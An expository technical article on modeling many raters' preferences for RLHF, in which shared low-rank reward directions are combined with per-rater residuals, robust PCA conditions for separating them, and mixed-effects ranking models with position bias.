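# Low-rank-plus-individual-residual models of many raters' rewards

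## Many raters, one shared set of reward directions, and what it misses

Low-rank-plus-individual-residual models describe the preferences of many people at once. Each person compares pairs of outputs, typically two answers from a language model or two generated images, and the models fit a scoring function, called the reward, to these choices. Each person's reward is a mixture of a few directions that everyone shares, plus a correction specific to that person. Recommender systems use the same kind of shared mixture to predict what a customer will like from what similar customers liked. The correction is less settled, largely because it is unclear whether a small amount of data is enough to estimate it.

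The main application here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from people's comparisons. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system with a single reward can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or alternate in proportion, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can do better if it has a usable reward for that person.

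### From comparisons to reward vectors

Call anyone whose comparisons go into the fit a rater. The standard link between a reward and a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal rewards, the rater chooses each with probability 0.5. The probability of choosing the option with the higher reward rises to 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The more consistently a rater chooses, the larger the fitted gaps.

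In the standard construction, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (roughly, the last word fragment) into one score. Write that internal state as e(x,y), a list of d features for prompt x and response y. The linear layer is a list of d weights. For rater u, these weights form the reward vector θ_u, and the reward is e(x,y)ᵀθ_u. Given a pair of responses with feature difference Δ, the rater chooses the first with probability σ(Δᵀθ_u). *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference geometrically as a direction in feature space, and a pair is consistent with it when the difference between the chosen and the rejected response points the same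 way.

The reward vectors of N raters form the columns of a d × N matrix, Θ. Pooled RLHF forces all N columns to be equal, which assumes one true ranking and treats every disagreement as noise. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a key limitation of the standard model. Letting the columns vary freely is the opposite extreme, and it very quickly requires more data than is available.

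### What low rank buys

A comparison constrains θ_u only along its own Δ, so a rater who makes m comparisons leaves at least d − m directions undetermined. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses d = 4,096. One of its datasets is PRISM, which contains conversations with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In the paper's split of PRISM, each rater supplies fewer than four training examples on average. A reward vector fitted to such a rater's data alone would be undetermined in more than 4,000 directions.

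LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, gets around this by making all raters share a small set of directions:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u.

V is a d × K matrix whose columns are the shared reward directions, and w_u holds K weights for how much rater u cares about each direction. All raters' comparisons help determine V. Only w_u has to be estimated from rater u's own comparisons, so those comparisons must determine K numbers instead of d. In matrix terms, Θ = VW, which has rank at most K. *Learning Sample-Specific Models with Low-Rank Personalized Regression* (2019) gives the same count for personalized regression, with K(d + N) numbers instead of dN. With 4,096 features, 1,000 raters and K = 8, this reduces the count from about 4.1 million to 40,768.

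New raters benefit most. With V held fixed, estimating w_u is an ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem with no false optima to get stuck in. Barreto and colleagues adapted a model of this kind to new synthetic raters with 30 comparisons each. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a separate model for each rater needed about 25 times as much data to match their factorized one, again with raters simulated by language models. (LoRe's own published accuracies are a poor guide, because Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, traced them to a preprocessing fault.)

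This approach assumes that preferences lie in a low-dimensional space, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The number of dimensions must be determined empirically, and it depends on how much data each rater gives. On a version of PRISM with synthetic annotations and 40 comparisons per rater, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six shared directions. People may still differ in more than six ways. More directions describe people better but need more comparisons to weight, so having only 40 comparisons limits how many directions are useful, and annotations written by a language model may well vary less than people do. Barreto and colleagues used more varied synthetic raters, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 features. Accuracy barely fell as the raters grew more diverse once the model had 32 or more learned features. They also warn that with too many features and parameters,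 the shared model can turn into a set of separate models, one for each rater.

The individual columns of V have no fixed meaning. As Eldagla and colleagues point out, replacing V by VR and w_u by R⁻¹w_u leaves every prediction unchanged for any invertible K × K matrix R. The data can identify the shared subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of the columns, but not the columns themselves. Without further constraints, it is therefore arbitrary to label a column "conciseness" or "formality", the examples given in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

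The other detail is the sign of the weights. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so a rater who dislikes what others like needs a column of V pointing the opposite way. Eldagla and colleagues drop this requirement, and so does *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a democratic procedure for choosing among raters' reward models. The rest of this discussion allows weights of any sign so that the shared directions can fit as many raters as possible.

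### What projection loses

If a rater's true reward vector θ_u lies partly outside the shared subspace, the closest vector inside it is the projection Pθ_u, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, or VVᵀ when the columns of V have length one and are at right angles to each other. No choice of w_u can capture the remaining part, (I − P)θ_u, where I is the identity matrix.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let the features be accuracy, brevity, warmth, formality and religious observance, the last measuring how well a response respects the rules of the rater's religion. Let the two shared directions be

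- v₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, which rewards accuracy and brevity together;
- v₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, which rewards warmth and formality together.

One rater has θ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 2). This person cares about all the usual things and cares twice as much about observance. The inner products with v₁ and v₂ are both √2, so w = (√2, √2), and the projection is

√2 v₁ + √2 v₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

The lost part is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Its squared length is 4 and the whole vector's is 8, so by this measure half of what this rater values is lost.

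Now the rater asks for a recipe. Response A has slightly more reliable instructions than response B (0.5 better on accuracy) but uses an ingredient that the rater's religion forbids (1 worse on observance). The other features are equal, so Δ = (0.5, 0, 0, 0, −1). The true reward gap is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, and the chance of choosing A is σ(−1.5) = 0.18. Under the projected vector, the gap is 0.5 and the chance is σ(0.5) = 0.62. A system built on the projection would therefore recommend recipe A, even though the rater would choose B about four times in five.

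How often this happens depends on the pairs. If responses varied independently and equally on all five features, following a normal distribution, the true and projected vectors would disagree about the better response in a quarter of all pairs, because the angle between them is 45 degrees. If only one pair in fifty involved religion, they could disagree on at most 2% of pairs. Held-out accuracy, the share of winners the model predicts correctly among comparisons not used to fit it, would then barely fall, though the rater might consider those few pairs the most important.

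In practice, the true θ_u is unknown, so the procedure estimates w_u from the rater's choices instead of projecting, and the missing observance direction affects that estimate. The model treats choices driven by observance as noise, so the rater seems less consistent than they are. In the example, the fitted weights would be more than a third too small if feature differences were independent and standard normal. If observant responses also tended to be formal, the fit would use formality as a proxy for observance. The weight on v₂ would rise, and the rater would get formal answers to questions that had nothing to do with religion.

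Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that directions outside a small subspace can carry something a person would recognize as a value. They used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variance in the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, then tested the top 100 as reward directions. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the direction that did best on linguistic creativity ranked 38th by variance, so a model that kept only the first eight would drop it. Its accuracy was 98%, against 87.5% for a conventionally trained single reward. Choosing the best of 100 directions on a category that may hold fewer than a hundred examples inflates that accuracy, and the ranking reflects how responses vary, which may differ from how raters vary. Still, low variance is a poor test of whether a direction matters.

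### Adding a residual

The obvious repair is to store the missing part separately for each rater:

θ_u = V w_u + b_u.

The vector b_u is the residual. In the example, b = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), and the model reproduces the rater exactly using two weights, one correction, and the index of the corrected feature.

The split is uninformative unless b_u is restricted, because setting w_u = 0 and b_u = θ_u fits any rater and again requires d numbers for each one. Robust PCA gives conditions under which a restriction is enough to make the two parts separable. The resulting residual need not equal the lost part (I − P)θ_u. For example, a rater with θ = (3, 1, 1, 1, 0) differs from (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) only in caring more about accuracy. Projection gives (2, 2, 1, 1, 0) and a lost part of (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), as if the rater had a special dislike of brevity. The residual (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) has one nonzero entry and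 describes the rater better, though part of it lies inside the shared subspace.

If the residuals are the columns of a matrix B, then Θ = VW + B. Different restrictions on B express different assumptions about how individual raters depart from the shared reward directions, and most of these assumptions take one of three forms.

**A few features for each rater.** Every column of B may be nonzero, but each has at most k nonzero entries. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure. The observant rater fits it with k = 1, and another rater's single nonzero entry might be for a different feature. Each rater needs K + k values plus the positions of the k entries.

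**A few raters may differ on everything.** In this case, nearly all columns of B are zero and a handful are full. In a pool of 1,000, for example, five people might read the instructions differently, come from a community whose priorities the other 995 do not share, or click at random. We cannot tell from this pattern alone whether a rater disagrees on principle or is careless. Each full column also has d numbers to estimate, so these few raters would have to supply many comparisons.

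**Small differences everywhere.** *Undertone* (2026), which predicts a person's ratings of images, assumes that every entry in the residual matrix is nonzero but small. Ten ratings cannot determine a person's weights, so it assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution around the average of other raters' weights, with a spread estimated from those raters. If a person has given no ratings, it uses the average weights to make its prediction.

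The choice among these matters because small differences can add up. With 4,096 features, a residual whose entries all equal 1/32 has squared length 4, the same as a residual whose only nonzero entry is the 2 for observance. A penalty on squared length, which corresponds to assuming a normal distribution, is therefore the same for both. A penalty on the number of nonzero entries is 1 for the observance residual and 4,096 for the diffuse one. The sum of absolute values, the usual computable substitute for that count, is 2 for the observance residual and 128 for the diffuse one. A method that penalizes nonzero entries will tend to keep the strong, isolated value and erase the diffuse residual, regardless of which better describes the rater.

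Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. In the example, religious observance is one entry because it is a named feature. The 4,096 coordinates of a language model's internal state have no such names, and a value that a person would describe in two words may be spread over hundreds of them. Rotating the axes can turn one nonzero entry into thousands without changing the length of b_u. Assuming that each rater needs only a few features is therefore much more plausible for a list of named attributes than for raw embeddings.

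### Personal terms that stay inside the subspace

Several papers include a personal term that looks like b_u but represents something different. Eldagla and colleagues write each rater's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, a population average plus an individual deviation. The reward vector is then V(w̄ + δ_u), and its personal part, Vδ_u, is still a mixture of the shared directions. Multiplying this in-subspace deviation by I − P gives zero, which is a quick way to distinguish it from b_u.

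In the five-feature example, let the average rater be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). A rater with θ = (3, 3, 1, 1, 0) differs from the average by (2, 2, 0, 0, 0). This difference is large, but the low-rank model captures it fully because it lies entirely along v₁. The model cannot capture the observant rater's weight on the fifth feature, whatever value δ_u takes, because every shared direction has a zero in the fifth place.

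A term that looks like an individual residual in a model's notation may still be confined to the shared directions. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models taste in generated images and writes a rater's weights as G + b_u, where G is common to everyone and b_u is normally distributed. It starts with about 512 visual attributes and compresses them into 50 shared scores, to avoid overfitting when each person supplies only a handful of comparisons. The b_u term adjusts the weights on those 50 scores. If the scores are counted as the features, b_u could be called a residual around the single vector G, with small differences on every feature. But the original attributes are the better basis for judging which values the model misses. Because b_u cannot recover an attribute that the compression discarded, it counts as an in-subspace deviation.

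True residuals are similarly limited, because they can restore only what the features e(x,y) encode. Barreto and colleagues refitted the final layer for each synthetic rater on features learned from pooled data, and the result did no better than the model with no personalization. They suggest that features learned without distinguishing raters fail to capture how the raters vary.

### Two risks

Pal and colleagues motivate their model by noting that methods relying on a shared low-dimensional representation cannot capture the peculiarities of individual users, and that fine-tuning a whole model for users with little data may overfit. In θ_u = V w_u + b_u, the residual b_u therefore needs enough freedom to capture a user's real values but not so much that it fits noise.

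A model can avoid losing a real value when the data include comparisons that involve it. About seven pairs like the recipe example give, on average, odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true vector over the projected one. This assumes that someone already suspects the rater is religiously observant and asks only about that. If one comparison in ten involves religion, the rater needs to make about seventy comparisons. Many real raters never make that many, and the low-rank model will keep treating their choices as inconsistency.

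Even a very sparse residual can fit noise. Suppose a rater decides ten comparisons by coin flip, and the fit can use any one of 4,096 features to explain the choices. Each feature has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten choices, in one direction or the other. If the features vary independently, about eight will match by luck, and any of them could be misread as a strong personal value. With twenty coin flips, the expected number of matches falls below 0.01.

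## Robust PCA: when a low-rank part and a sparse part can be told apart

Splitting Θ into VW and B is a case of an older statistical problem, recovering a low-rank matrix and a sparse one from their sum. Methods for this are called robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), and their theory is most complete when every entry of the summed matrix is observed. For rewards, that would mean knowing all N reward vectors exactly and asking only which values are shared and which are personal. Nobody has such a matrix, but the ideal case still matters because comparisons depend on the raters only through Θ, so no number of comparisons can resolve a split that Θ itself leaves ambiguous.

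Ordinary PCA finds the K directions that leave the smallest sum of squared errors. Because the errors are squared, a few very large entries can change those directions a lot. Suppose 100 raters score the five features from the earlier example (accuracy, brevity, warmth, formality and religious observance). They all have the reward vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), except for one rater who also puts a weight of 30 on observance. The best single direction is then almost entirely observance, and projecting the other 99 raters' reward vectors onto it keeps less than 2% of their squared length.

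### Principal component pursuit

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, analyzed a replacement that they call principal component pursuit. Write M for the known matrix (here Θ), L for its low-rank part (VW) and S for its sparse part (B). The method solves

minimize ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M.

‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of S. The nuclear norm, ‖L‖_*, is the sum of the singular values of L. L can be written as a sum of mutually orthogonal rank-one matrices, each pairing one direction in feature space with a list of raters' weights on it. The singular values are the sizes of these matrices. Rank counts the nonzero singular values, so the nuclear norm relates to rank as ‖S‖₁ relates to the number of nonzero entries in S. Minimizing the rank and the number of nonzero entries directly is intractable in general, but replacing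 them with these norms makes the problem convex.

Candès and colleagues set λ = 1/√max(d, N). Two extreme n × n matrices show why this is a sensible middle value. A matrix with a single nonzero entry of size a adds a to the objective if it is placed in L, but only a/√n if it is placed in S, so the minimum puts it in S. A matrix whose entries all equal a has rank one and adds na in L but na√n in S, so the minimum puts it in L. In the example with 100 raters, λ is 0.1 and the minimum is exactly the right split, with one shared direction, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and one personal entry of 30.

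The recovery theorem assumes that the nonzero entries of S sit at uniformly random positions. Their sizes and signs can be anything. For an n × n matrix, the minimum is then exactly the true L and S, with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰ for some constant c, provided that

- the rank K is at most ρ_r n / (μ (log n)²), and
- S has at most ρ_s n² nonzero entries.

Here ρ_r and ρ_s are fixed positive constants, and μ measures how concentrated L is on a few features or raters. For a d × N matrix, the smaller dimension replaces n in the numerator of the rank limit, the larger replaces n inside the logarithm, and dN replaces n².

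A fixed share of all entries may therefore be personal, and those entries may be of any size, yet robust PCA still recovers both parts exactly. The theorem describes how the limits grow with the size of the matrix, but it doesn't guarantee recovery for any particular dataset. With 4,096 features and 1,000 raters, the rank limit is about 14ρ_r/μ. The theorem gives no value for ρ_r, so we can't use it to confirm that even eight shared directions are few enough.

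Later work has mostly kept the model and changed how it is fitted. According to the overview in *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026), nonconvex methods that search for the low-rank factors directly can match the guarantees of convex methods with much less computation, given a good starting point. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ₀ Alternating Minimization* (2026) returns to penalizing the number of nonzero entries in the sparse part. In its experiments, this was better than earlier algorithms at finding which entries are nonzero, which for raters means identifying who has an unusual value and what it concerns.

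### Shared directions that are sparse

The number μ comes from the incoherence condition. Let the columns of U be K perpendicular unit vectors that span the shared subspace, and let the columns of Q do the same for the raters' weights. The condition requires that

- every row of U, one per feature, has squared length at most μK/d;
- every row of Q, one per rater, has squared length at most μK/N;
- every entry of UQᵀ is at most √(μK/(dN)) in absolute value.

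If the shared directions spread evenly over all features and raters, μ can be as low as 1. If one shared direction consists of a single feature, that feature's row of U has length 1, so μ must be at least d/K. With d = 4,096 and K = 8, this lower bound is 512, and the rank limit shrinks by the same factor.

An example with raters shows why the condition is needed. Suppose that 1,000 people differ in how much they care about religious observance, and that observance is a single feature. Their weights on it fill one row of Θ. That row is a rank-one matrix, so it could be a shared direction. It is also very sparse, with one nonzero entry per person out of 4,096, so it could equally be 1,000 personal values that happen to concern the same thing. Both interpretations give the same Θ, so we can't tell from Θ alone which is correct.

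This creates a trade-off in choosing features. Named attributes suit sparse residuals better than embeddings do, but they also make it likely that some shared directions are single attributes, which incoherence rules out. In an embedding, shared directions probably spread over many coordinates, as the theorem requires.

### Residuals that many raters share

The split can also fail because S is low-rank. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) gives an extreme case in which one column of S is the exact negative of the same column of L. For raters, this is a person whose reward vector is zero. No method can distinguish someone who cares about nothing from someone who has ordinary shared values and a personal correction that cancels them. A more realistic case of a low-rank S is a group of people who depart from the shared directions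 in the same way.

Suppose that g raters share k unusual features and give each of them a weight of a. Their residuals form a k × g block of equal entries. Suppose also that the block is isolated, meaning that these features and raters play no part in the rest of the matrix. The block has rank one, and its only singular value is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

√(kg × a²) = a√(kg).

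This is what it costs as part of L. As part of S, it costs λ times the sum of its absolute entries, or λakg. Counting it as sparse is cheaper when λakg < a√(kg), or √(kg) < 1/λ. With λ = 1/√max(d, N), this becomes

kg < max(d, N).

The size a cancels, so it makes no difference how strongly the group feels. For an isolated block, the minimum puts everything in L or everything in S, unless the two penalties are equal. The table shows some penalties for 4,096 features and 1,000 raters, with λ = 1/64 and a = 1.

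| Who differs | kg | Cost in L | Cost in S | Where the block goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, on 1 feature | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | S |
| 1 rater, on 200 features | 200 | 14.1 | 3.1 | S |
| 50 raters, on the same 20 features | 1,000 | 31.6 | 15.6 | S |
| 200 raters, on the same 40 features | 8,000 | 89.4 | 125 | L |
| All 1,000 raters, on the same feature | 1,000 | 31.6 | 15.6 | S |

For a lone dissenter, g = 1 and k cannot exceed d, so the penalty for using S is never larger than the penalty for using L. When a bloc of 200 people shares 40 unusual features, those shared features go into L. The last row is the sparse shared direction again. A value that all 1,000 raters hold still counts as 1,000 personal corrections because it concerns only one feature.

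People with an unusual value also have ordinary ones, so real blocks are not isolated. The nuclear norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the nuclear norms, so overlap with the rest of L can lower the penalty for putting a block in L but cannot raise it. Robust PCA may therefore assign a bloc to L at a smaller size than the formula gives.

If Θ is known, neither outcome changes anyone's reward, because L + S equals Θ either way. The outcome matters for a minority once a system treats L and S differently. A dissenter whose value is in S keeps it even if nobody else shares it, but loses it if the developers discard S as noise. Other people's data also doesn't help estimate that value, even when 49 others hold it too. A bloc in L has its own shared direction, so a new member has to reveal only one weight, whereas someone relying on S would have to reveal 40 separate entries.

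The bloc is sure to stay in L only if the number of shared directions can grow, but most reward models fix this number, K, in advance. If the bloc's 200 raters share 40 unusual values of size 0.2, their direction has a singular value of about 18. A direction on which all 1,000 raters have a typical weight of 1 has a singular value of about 32. If at least K directions are this strong, the bloc's direction falls outside the top K, and the model can represent its members' unusual values only through individual corrections.

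The threshold also depends on which dimension is larger. When raters outnumber features, the condition is g/N < 1/k, so a group that shares five unusual features stays in S until it makes up a fifth of all raters. When features outnumber raters, the limit is a fixed number of people, g < d/k, which is 409 if 10 of 4,096 features are unusual. A group that makes up 30% of raters is below this limit in a pool of 1,000 and above it in a pool of 2,000, so recruiting more raters in the same proportions can turn a set of personal exceptions into a shared direction. For a general λ the limit is kg < 1/λ², so anyone who tunes λ for accuracy is also deciding, probably without noticing, how large a group must be before its values count as shared.

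### Guarantees when residuals cluster

Random positions are a poor assumption for values, because people who share a religion, a profession or a disability tend to have nonzero entries on the same features. Two other analyses do not assume random positions, but both limit how many raters may share an unusual feature.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues multiply the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of S by a measure of L's incoherence, and require the product to be below 1/12. For an n × n matrix L of rank K, this measure is at least √(K/n), which is 0.044 with 4,096 features, 4,096 raters and eight shared directions. The condition then allows each rater to have at most one unusual feature, and each feature to be unusual for at most one rater.

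Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, obtained much looser limits. In the best case, where the shared directions and the weights are spread perfectly evenly, their result permits d/(15K) nonzero entries per rater and N/(15K) raters per feature. With 4,096 features, 1,000 raters and K = 8, a rater may have 34 unusual features, but only eight raters, under 1% of the pool, may share each one. Many real minorities are larger. These conditions are sufficient, so the split may well succeed beyond them. The block calculation suggests that it often does, but it covers only the isolated case.

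### Setting whole raters apart

Some people may differ from the shared directions on nearly everything. Principal component pursuit is badly suited to them, since their columns of S are full. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, changed the penalty so that it applies to whole columns:

minimize ‖L‖_* + λ‖C‖₁,₂ subject to L + C = M,

where ‖C‖₁,₂ is the sum of the lengths of the columns of C. This penalty tends to make entire columns zero, and the raters whose columns remain are the outliers. Some models of crowdsourced ranking use a similar group penalty to single out annotators who deviate from a common ranking.

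Outlier Pursuit is guaranteed to recover the shared subspace and the identities of the raters who lie outside it exactly, but not L for those raters. Because an outlier's whole column may be arbitrary, the data do not determine which part of it came from the shared directions, and the method will generally put some of that rater's reward in L and some in C. It can therefore identify a rater as different without establishing which values that rater shares with everyone else.

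If γ is the share of outliers, the guarantee holds when

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μK).

Here μ concerns only the raters' weights, and it requires each shared direction to have enough ordinary raters who support it. With K = 8 and μ = 1, γ can be at most 0.92%, or nine raters in 1,000. If γ ≥ 1/(K + 1), the problem can be unidentifiable, so no method can be guaranteed to work. Suppose the ordinary raters divide equally among K directions, so that (1 − γ)/K of the pool supports each one. If an outlying group has its own direction and at least as many members, it can't be distinguished from the supporters of a shared direction. With eight directions, this happens when γ reaches about 11%.

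Between 0.92% and 11%, success depends largely on whether the outliers agree with each other. Xu and colleagues tested this on 400 × 400 matrices. When each outlier was a separate random vector, the method succeeded with 100 of them, a quarter of all columns, even at rank 20. When the outliers were identical copies of one vector, it succeeded only while the product of the rank and the number of outliers stayed below a fixed level. The block arithmetic explains the difference, because g identical columns of length ℓ add a penalty of ℓ√g in L and λℓg in C, so the group moves into L once g exceeds 1/λ². It is therefore easier to separate 250 people from the rest when their quirks are unrelated than when they agree.

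Outlier Pursuit is useful for reward models built on embeddings because its result doesn't depend on whether a value occupies one coordinate or a thousand. Rotating the feature axes changes neither the lengths of columns nor the singular values. The disadvantage is that a rater with a single unusual feature counts as an outlier, just like one who differs on everything. If every rater has a few personal values, then everyone is an outlier and the guarantee doesn't apply. Pal and colleagues make this assumption when they give each user a sparse vector, and they state separate identifiability conditions for it.

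Xu and colleagues mixed 220 images of the handwritten digit 1 with 11 images of the digit 7 and ranked the images by the length of their columns in C. All the 7s stood out, but so did two 1s written in an unusual style. Similarly, C alone wouldn't distinguish raters who click carelessly from raters with uncommon but sincere values.

### Adding noise

If M also contains small errors in every entry, the equation L + S = M is too strict. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, relaxed it to ‖M − L − S‖_F ≤ δ, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries and δ bounds the noise. They proved that the combined error in L and S is at most a constant times nδ. Small noise therefore causes only a bounded error, but the bound is very loose. If each entry has independent noise with standard deviation σ, then δ is about σn, and the bound allows a typical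 error per entry of order nσ, which is a thousand times the noise when n = 1,000.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA*, found that the convex method does far better in simulations than this bound implies, and proved a much tighter one for random noise. They put a price on the squared misfit instead of capping it:

minimize ½‖M − L − S‖_F² + λ‖L‖_* + τ‖S‖₁.

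When K and μ are bounded and the nonzero singular values of L are similar in size, the typical error per entry of L is of order σ√(K/n). With K = 8 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.09σ, ignoring constants. The noise averages out because many raters contribute to each shared direction.

This bound applies only to L. S cannot benefit in the same way because, even if L were known perfectly, each personal entry would appear in M only once, with noise σ added, however many other raters there were. After L is subtracted, the penalty sets anything smaller than τ in absolute value to zero and shrinks everything else by τ. Chen and colleagues used τ = 2σ√(log n) in their simulations. For n = 1,000 this is 5.3σ, so the penalty sets personal values smaller than about five times the noise level to zero.

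Part of S can end up in L when the nonzero entries of S all have the same sign. The guarantee assumes that their signs are random, and Chen and colleagues give an example where they aren't. In it, a randomly chosen fraction 1/log n of the entries (about 14% for n = 1,000) are equal to 5σ. This matrix is the sum of a constant matrix, whose entries all equal the average of about 0.7σ, and a fluctuation that looks like noise. The constant matrix has rank one, and in their experiments the method added it to L. If the entries are raters' values, the method assigns everyone about a seventh of the value, whether or not they hold it. This can happen whenever many people have weak preferences with the same sign, even if those people are scattered at random rather than forming a bloc.

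### From reward vectors to comparisons

All these results apply when M is given, exactly or with noise in each entry. A preference dataset contains choices rather than entries of Θ, and each choice is a noisy yes-or-no signal about one combination Δᵀθ_u. One could first fit a reward vector to each rater separately and then apply robust PCA to the results, but the errors would not resemble small independent noise. With the usual penalty on squared length, a vector fitted to m comparisons is a linear combination of the m feature differences that the rater saw. For a rater with four comparisons and 4,096 features, the vector lies in a four-dimensional space that depends on which pairs the researchers showed them, so any pattern in the resulting matrix might come from the selection of pairs.

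Of these theories, the closest to the real situation is Agarwal, Negahban and Wainwright's, in *Noisy matrix decomposition via convex relaxation* (2011). They allow the data to be linear measurements of the matrix instead of its entries. One of their applications is a set of regressions whose coefficient vectors together form a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one. With one regression per rater, this is Θ = VW + B. They replace incoherence with a milder limit on the largest entries of L, but in return they guarantee only approximate recovery, with a bound on how ambiguous the split can be. They argue that noisy data rarely permit more. Their regressions have numerical outcomes and share one set of inputs, as if every rater had scored the same responses on a continuous scale, so the theory doesn't cover raters who each choose between different pairs.

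The other difference is the purpose of the sparse part. Candès and colleagues list predicting users' tastes among their applications, and there S holds noisy or tampered ratings that the method should correct. They note that S is sometimes the object of interest, as in surveillance video, where L is the static background and S is whatever moves. Personal values are also of interest, but ratings can be missing, whereas a camera records every pixel of every frame. For incomplete matrices, Candès and colleagues prove a theorem that assumes a random 10% of entries are visible and a small share of those are corrupted. It guarantees exact recovery of L, including the 90% of entries that nobody saw, because these follow from other raters' data. It doesn't guarantee recovery of S at the unseen entries, because a missing entry of S has no connection to anything else in the matrix.

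For example, if a religious rater's comparisons never touch on religion, changing their personal entry for observance from 0 to 2 doesn't change the probability of any choice they made. Only the penalty affects that entry, and it sets the entry to zero.

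## Mixed-effects HodgeRank: a common ranking plus a few deviating annotators

Some models of crowdsourced ranking fit the shared and personal parts directly to raters' choices, without needing their reward vectors first. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, proposed such a model, and Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, extended it to items described by features. (The first author is not the Xu of Outlier Pursuit.) The model is θ_u = V w_u + b_u with a single shared direction, to which every rater gives a weight of exactly 1:

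θ_u = η + b_u.

Here η is the vector of common weights and b_u (written ξ_u in the 2018 paper) is the rater's deviation from them. Any difference from the consensus must go into b_u. A rater who chooses at random has b_u = −η, one who reverses every judgement has b_u = −2η, and one who holds the common values twice as strongly has b_u = η. A low-rank model could describe each of these raters with a single weight.

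The name comes from HodgeRank, a 2011 method that fits one score per item by least squares and treats the residual as cycles. Suppose three raters rank three items as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. HodgeRank gives all three items the same score. Xu and colleagues split such cycles into personal rankings, noise, and a habit of clicking on one side of the screen.

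### Position bias

If Δ is the feature difference between the left and right items, the probability that rater u chooses the left one is

σ(Δᵀ(η + b_u) + γ_u).

The number γ_u is the rater's position bias. A rater with γ_u = 3 clicks the left of two equally good items 95% of the time. The 2018 paper also fits two other versions of the model, one that replaces σ with the normal distribution function (the Thurstone–Mosteller model) and a linear one with squared error.

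If a rater always clicks left, their clicks carry no information about the items. Without γ_u, those clicks would be fitted as preferences, and items that happened to appear on the left would look like the rater's favorites. Separating γ_u from b_u keeps this kind of carelessness out of the estimate of the rater's personal values. It also lets developers correct for careless clicking without discarding everyone who disagrees with the majority.

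The linear version can fail to separate position bias from personal taste. To fit a rater who always clicks left, it must predict the same number for every pair, which requires b_u = −η as well as a position bias. In a dataset of image-quality judgements, nine of the ten raters with the strongest apparent personal tastes under this version had clicked one side almost every time. In the Bradley–Terry version, a large γ_u is enough to fit such clicks, and b_u can stay at zero.

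All this depends on the items being assigned to left and right at random. If the better item is usually on the left, even a careful rater will usually click left. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, which is evidence of bias only if the order was random. With an automated evaluator, researchers can measure the bias by swapping the two items and asking again, as *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does.

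The most biased rater in the image-quality data was easy to spot, with 96 left clicks and no right clicks. Xu and colleagues found that the website had preselected the left button. Raters who click one side only when tired or unsure are harder to find. To detect them, *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives each rater's bias variable an artificial twin, which has the same correlations with the other variables but no real effect. The method flags a rater when the real variable enters the model before both its twin and a cutoff. It sets the cutoff by estimating the number of false alarms from the number of twins that enter before both the cutoff and their real variables. In simulations with 50 biased raters out of 150 and a target of 10% false alarms, the method found 48 to 50 of the biased raters, with actual false-alarm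 rates of 10% to 13%. In a dataset where people judged which of two faces was older, it flagged 17 raters, including one with 32 left clicks and 48 right clicks. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

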